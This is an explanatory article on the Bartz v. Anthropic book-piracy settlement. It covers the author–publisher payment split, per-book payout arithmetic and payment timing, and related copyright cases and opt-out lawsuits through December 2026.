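Educational works have no default split because their contracts vary too much, according to the Authors Guild's *Slides from Anthropic Settlement What Authors Should Know* (2025). The parties decided in advance which books count as educational and marked them on the Works List. Owners of these books give the percentage in their contract, make a good-faith estimate or state that they do not know, as Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains.

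Many publishing contracts return the rights to the author after a book goes out of print. An author who has the rights back, or who self-published and never gave them away, is the sole owner and receives the whole award. Authors can also claim if their publisher has closed.

Writer Beware reports that some authors resent giving publishers half. An even split can also be wrong for a particular book if its contract entitles the author to more.

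The publishers' claim to a share rests first on ownership. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Q&A* (2025) explains that under a typical contract the publisher is the legal owner of the right to reproduce the book and the author is the beneficial owner. Dave Hansen, the executive director of Authors Alliance, has therefore pointed out that the settlement was never with authors alone. He is right about the settlement, but the lawsuit was on behalf of authors alone until Alsup widened the class.

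The case for an even split rests on publishing contracts, which commonly divide the proceeds of infringement lawsuits equally, according to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*. Half is also much more than an author's usual royalty on a sale. Hachette accepts the default in most cases, according to its *Anthropic Settlement Claims Process FAQs*. The even split therefore seems fair as a general rule for trade books, and because it is optional, it avoids the imposed percentage that Alsup had feared.

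Authors may not find it easy to enforce a contract that gives them a larger share. If the owners of a book disagree, the settlement administrator first helps them negotiate. After that, either side can take the dispute to Theodore Cheng, a neutral special master appointed by the court, whose decision is final. Class counsel cannot take the author's side, because they represent publishers too.

The law professor Lea Bishop and another objector, Ruden, argued that this process should have included authors' agents and that Cheng's appointment would favor publishers. Martínez-Olguín overruled their objections because she had reviewed Cheng's credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts of interest. That is a good answer to the charge of bias, but she did not explain why agents had no role. An agent would know the contract and could argue from it, while an author without an agent may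 face a publisher's legal department alone. The sum at stake is also often too small to justify hiring a lawyer. For example, an author entitled to 60% instead of 50% would gain about $313.

### What one book pays

The calculation below shows the deductions from the payment for a trade book, based on the 440,490 claimed works and excluding interest. The starting amount is higher than the $3,109 per listed work because claimants also share the money for unclaimed books.

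| Step | Amount per claimed work |
|---|---|
| Gross award | $3,405 |
| Class counsel's fee | −$231 |
| Past expenses and reserve for future costs | −$47 |
| Named plaintiffs' awards | −$0.10 |
| Left for the owners | $3,127 |
| Author's half | $1,564 |

Publishers also receive half, but some collect it on thousands of books. The British publisher Bloomsbury told investors in *$1.5bn Anthropic Settlement Approved* (2026) that 14,087 of its titles were on the list and that it would divide the money equally with its authors. Its half would be about $21 million at $3,000 per title, or about $22 million at the $3,127 above.

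### The first payments and the last installment

The administrator planned to send the first payments in the week of November 23, 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. They would cover about 70% of each award, which matches the payment schedule, under which Anthropic owed $1.05 billion of the $1.5 billion by September 25.

*Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, which sells writing software, put the first payment at $2,203.56 per book. The settlement website's home page has no dollar figure, but this one is plausible because it is 70% of the $3,127 calculated above. An author with a half share would get about $1,102 at first and about $460 later.

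*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that money was reaching authors that week. Bloomsbury first received £7.2 million ($9.3 million), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). Half of the first payment on all 14,087 titles would have been about $15.5 million, so Bloomsbury received around 60% of that. Possible reasons for the shortfall include disputed splits, unclaimed titles and books whose rights had returned to their authors.

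The first round of payments covered only works whose owners agreed on the split. Owners could check each other's claimed percentages in an online portal, which TAA's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) had described in August. On November 13, the administrator notified owners who were due for payment, and they had until November 20 to dispute an allocation. A dispute moved the work to a later round, which gave authors who needed the money soon a reason to accept an equal split, even if their contract might have entitled them to more.

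The remaining 30% depends on Anthropic's last installment of $450 million, originally due by September 25, 2027. Entangled Text reported that the company's stock-market debut on November 19, 2026, had made the installment due within 30 days, or by about December 19. Faisal also linked the final deposit to the debut. Both reports fit the agreement's early-payment terms, but the settlement website said the rest would be paid only after Anthropic's final payment and gave no date. The earlier deadline is therefore likely but not confirmed.

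## What the case left undecided, up to December 2026

Anthropic presents *Bartz* as a victory on fair use, the question that matters most to AI companies. When Judge Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement in July 2026, the company's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said the ruling that training on books is fair use "remains the law today", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic’s $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

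Some of the authors partly agree. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, the named plaintiff Charles Graeber said he was proud that a "ragtag bunch of authors" had got a meaningful sum out of Anthropic, but he hesitated to call it an all-out win. He had passed up so many jobs for the case that he considered himself "much poorer". Andrea Bartz said that fair use makes little sense when AI companies use authors' books to produce texts that compete with them. NPR suggested that AI companies may have won more than the publishing industry.

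Publishers' groups stress the piracy instead, and the message that its cost sends to other AI companies.

The settlement's critics and defenders are describing different parts of Judge Alsup's ruling. Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion because of the part on piracy, while the part on training may be worth far more to the company, but only if other courts agree with it.

### What the ruling binds

A US district court's ruling does not bind other district judges, even in the same courthouse, though they may find its reasoning persuasive. They are bound only by the appeals court for their region and the Supreme Court. Sridhar is right that no court has overturned Alsup's ruling, but calling it "the law" makes one judge's opinion sound like a settled rule. In July 2026 Writer Beware cited a count of 128 AI lawsuits, and the judges in the other cases are free to disagree with Alsup.

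After a trial, the authors could have appealed the ruling on training and Anthropic could have appealed the ruling on the pirated library, but the settlement ended the case first. The only petition then pending at the Ninth Circuit concerned class certification. Both sides had a reason to settle, since an appeal would have put at risk the part of the ruling each had won.

Alsup also never entered a judgment against Anthropic for the piracy. Copyright owners who sue separately therefore have to prove their own cases, and Anthropic can argue again that the downloads were fair use.

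### Kadrey v. Meta and the market for books

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case in Meta's favor. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on whether it harmed the market for their books. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks these lawsuits, they had presented no evidence of such harm.

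Although Meta won its case, future plaintiffs with good evidence of lost sales could use Chhabria's opinion against an AI company. Alsup had compared the fear of competing AI books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria rejected that comparison because a model can let one person produce a vast number of competing works with very little effort. He thought this kind of harm, called market dilution, would often make unlicensed training illegal. In his view, Meta won because the authors who sued it had made the wrong arguments.

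Chhabria was more favorable to the defendant on piracy. He judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose, training, while Alsup treated Anthropic's library as a separate use. Anthropic might have done better under Chhabria's approach, though it would still have had to explain why it kept books after deciding not to train on them.

The authors asked Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal, telling him that courts had already reached different answers, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. No Ninth Circuit ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

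### Thomson Reuters v. Ross, the first appeals court ruling

One appeals court has ruled on AI training, and the AI company, Ross Intelligence, lost. Ross, a startup that has since closed, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the search engine on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo matched a question with four to six passages and rated how well they answered it. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors add to opinions in the Westlaw database.

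In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) described this as the first US ruling on fair use in AI litigation. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed the ruling on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. It advertised itself against Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms switched.

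Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, drew a broad lesson from *Ross* in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan 2026). The argument has some merit. Ross lost even though its search engine never showed users a headnote, only passages from opinions that nobody owns. Alsup had relied partly on the fact that no one alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. *Ross* suggests that this may not protect a company whose product takes customers from the work it copied.

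But it is harder to show that Claude replaces a particular novel than to show that Ross replaced Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves also pointed out that Ross's AI was not generative, meaning it wrote nothing new. Her decision does not bind courts in California. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized the decision as a "disservice to fair use". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately. As of early December 2026, there was no reported appeals court decision on whether training a generative model on books is fair use.

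### Books outside the settlement

Many copyright owners whose books Anthropic pirated will receive nothing, because the settlement covers only books that met its registration and numbering rules. In a post that Writer Beware reproduced, one author complained that a publisher had failed to register three of the author's books but would still collect half the money for the two it did register. Garzanti and seven other Italian publishers asked to join the settlement, as did the British publisher Watkins Media.

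The novelist Victoria Pinder objected to how class counsel compiled the Works List. Her complaint appears to have involved group registration, which lets an owner register several works under one number. The list used registration numbers to identify books, so titles that shared a number could appear as a single entry. Pinder also argued that class counsel had not represented the class adequately.

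Martínez-Olguín gave much the same answer to everyone who wanted to add books to the list. In the final approval order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that the settlement does not affect claims over unlisted works, even works that seem to meet all the other criteria. The owners of those works can still sue. A reader commenting at Writer Beware thought she had given group registration much less attention than other objections and had not addressed Pinder's evidence of errors in the list.

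Her answer protects the owners' rights, but those rights vary greatly in value. An owner who cannot seek statutory damages has to prove actual loss or that Anthropic profited from the copying.

| Why the book is not on the list | Can its owner seek statutory damages? |
|---|---|
| No US registration, as with many foreign books | No |
| Registration came after the download and more than three months after publication | No |
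| Registration came before the download but more than five years after publication | Yes |
| Registration was on time, but the book has no ISBN or ASIN | Yes |
| Registration was on time, but several books share one number | Yes, though Anthropic could argue that they count as one work |

For owners in the first two rows, the $1 to $10 that Alsup estimated as actual loss would not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. Owners in the other rows have a stronger complaint, because their claims could be worth as much as those of class members, but they must find a lawyer and sue to collect anything. The five-year rule made proof easier, but an owner who registered in the sixth year may have an equally valid copyright.

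Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* said that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement and that the order might prompt more of them to sue.

### What class members can still sue over

The settlement leaves class members free to sue over Claude's output, past or future, and over Anthropic's conduct on or after August 25, 2025. An objector named Story complained that the settlement's release of claims was too narrow because it covered only past conduct. Martínez-Olguín replied that a narrow release is good for the class.

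The right to sue over output may be the more useful one. Alsup did not decide whether Claude's output can infringe, because the *Bartz* plaintiffs never raised the question. Music publishers have raised it in a case about song lyrics. At a hearing on October 30, 2026, the judge in that case called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In November a judge dismissed music publishers' claims that Anthropic and Dario Amodei had copied lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, but Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* noted that the publishers may amend their complaint.

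A class member could also sue if Anthropic trained a new model on their book today. But if the company used a scan of a copy it had bought, the author would have to persuade a court to reject Alsup's view of training.

The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any model or to license any book for future use. Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild told NPR that a license could let a company train on a book while forbidding it to produce summaries or sequels. He added that such deals are still rare because the big AI companies are all fighting lawsuits over training. A company that expects courts to let it train on books for free has little reason to buy a license.

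Martínez-Olguín refused requests for remedies such as deletion, citing Anthropic's statement that no model it had released commercially was trained on any part of the LibGen or PiLiMi files. If that is true, deleting Claude would not remove anything the company had learned from those files. No court has tested the statement, and it does not cover Books3, the scans of purchased books or any model that Anthropic has not released. Claude may therefore have been trained on other copies of many of the same books.

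The statement could help or hurt Anthropic in later lawsuits. If the pirated copies played no part in training Claude, authors will find it harder to claim a share of Claude's profits, but Anthropic will also find it harder to defend the downloads as a step toward training.

### The suits by owners who opted out

Writer Beware estimated in July 2026 that about a third of the writers who opted out of the settlement had sued. If the owners behind all 350 valid opt-outs won the maximum of $150,000 for each of their 1,802 works, Anthropic would owe about $270 million, less than a fifth of the settlement. The suits could matter more for the law, since any of them could take the questions that *Bartz* left open to the Ninth Circuit.

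Different judges may handle these cases. Anthropic had said it would ask Martínez-Olguín to consider whether other cases were related to *Bartz*, but she warned in April that she was unlikely to agree (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order*, 2026).

The journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors sued Anthropic and several other AI companies in December 2025. They accuse the companies of pirating their books for training and want up to $150,000 per work from each company. They chose not to bring a class action, arguing that such cases let AI companies settle valuable claims for "pennies on the dollar". ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm, had recruited the authors. The *Bartz* court had earlier made the firm change advertising that had not made clear that signing up meant leaving the settlement.

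A judge has since ruled that the authors must sue each company separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. The case against Anthropic, now called *Cambronne v. Anthropic*, continues. On October 1, 2026, the two sides chose private mediation and asked for a deadline of June 14, 2027. PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) cautions that this is not a sign that they are close to settling, because the court requires parties to choose such a process.

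In early 2026, ClaimsHero's recruiting emails advertised that Chicken Soup for the Soul, a publisher that has sold more than 500 million books, had joined the campaign and filed its own suit. The campaign accuses AI companies of downloading and using books without permission. Authors Alliance lists the publisher's case as a separate, individual action. Claims Journal reported in July that the opt-out suits were continuing, and no ruling on the publisher's claims had been reported by early December.

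Daniel Benjamin Gilbert sued in May 2026, also over the pirated library, and wants to prevent his publisher, Wiley, from sharing any award. His contract lets him keep the whole recovery if Wiley declines to pursue an infringer after he asks. Gilbert says Wiley did not answer within the 30 days he gave it. Wiley later filed a claim in the settlement, but his opt-out had already removed the book, because one owner's opt-out removes a book for all its owners. If he wins, he will avoid the even split with publishers that many authors resent.

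**Shakespeare.** On June 17, 2026, 100 authors, estates and publishers filed *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*. They are also suing Amodei and Ben Mann, who they say personally handled the downloads. They accuse the company of distributing pirated books as well, an issue that Alsup's ruling did not resolve, because BitTorrent, the file-sharing system that Anthropic used, can upload pieces of a file to other people while downloading it. Besides the usual statutory damages, they want up to $25,000 per violation under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the destruction of all infringing copies. Each plaintiff demands a separate jury trial. The court may not let so many plaintiffs proceed together, and no decision on that had been reported by early December.

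Anthropic has a defense that could defeat some opt-out claims without any ruling on fair use. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and in July 2026 the company argued that this limit barred one opt-out group's amended claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*. If the three years began with the LibGen download in June 2021, they ended in June 2024, two months before Bartz sued. But courts in the Ninth Circuit generally count from when owners discovered the copying or reasonably should have. Few authors could have known what Anthropic had downloaded before the *Bartz* litigation revealed it, so the defense looks weak against claims over the downloads themselves. The same limit applies to the surviving claims of owners of unlisted books.

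### The class member's appeal

On August 31, 2026, a class member whose objection Martínez-Olguín had overruled filed a notice of appeal. According to Writer Beware, she objected to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees. The normal deadline to appeal was August 19, though courts can extend it in some circumstances. The court told her the notice was not in the proper form and she had to refile it.

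Unlike the law firms' appeals over fees, a valid appeal against the settlement itself could have delayed payments to everyone. The novelist Courtney Milan, who followed the case closely, warned that the delay might be substantial. According to a November announcement on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments would go out that month. The announcement did not mention the appeal, and the administrator had evidently concluded that it did not prevent payment. No outcome of the appeal had been reported by early December. Even a successful appeal would concern the terms of the settlement and would not let the Ninth Circuit review Alsup's ruling on training.
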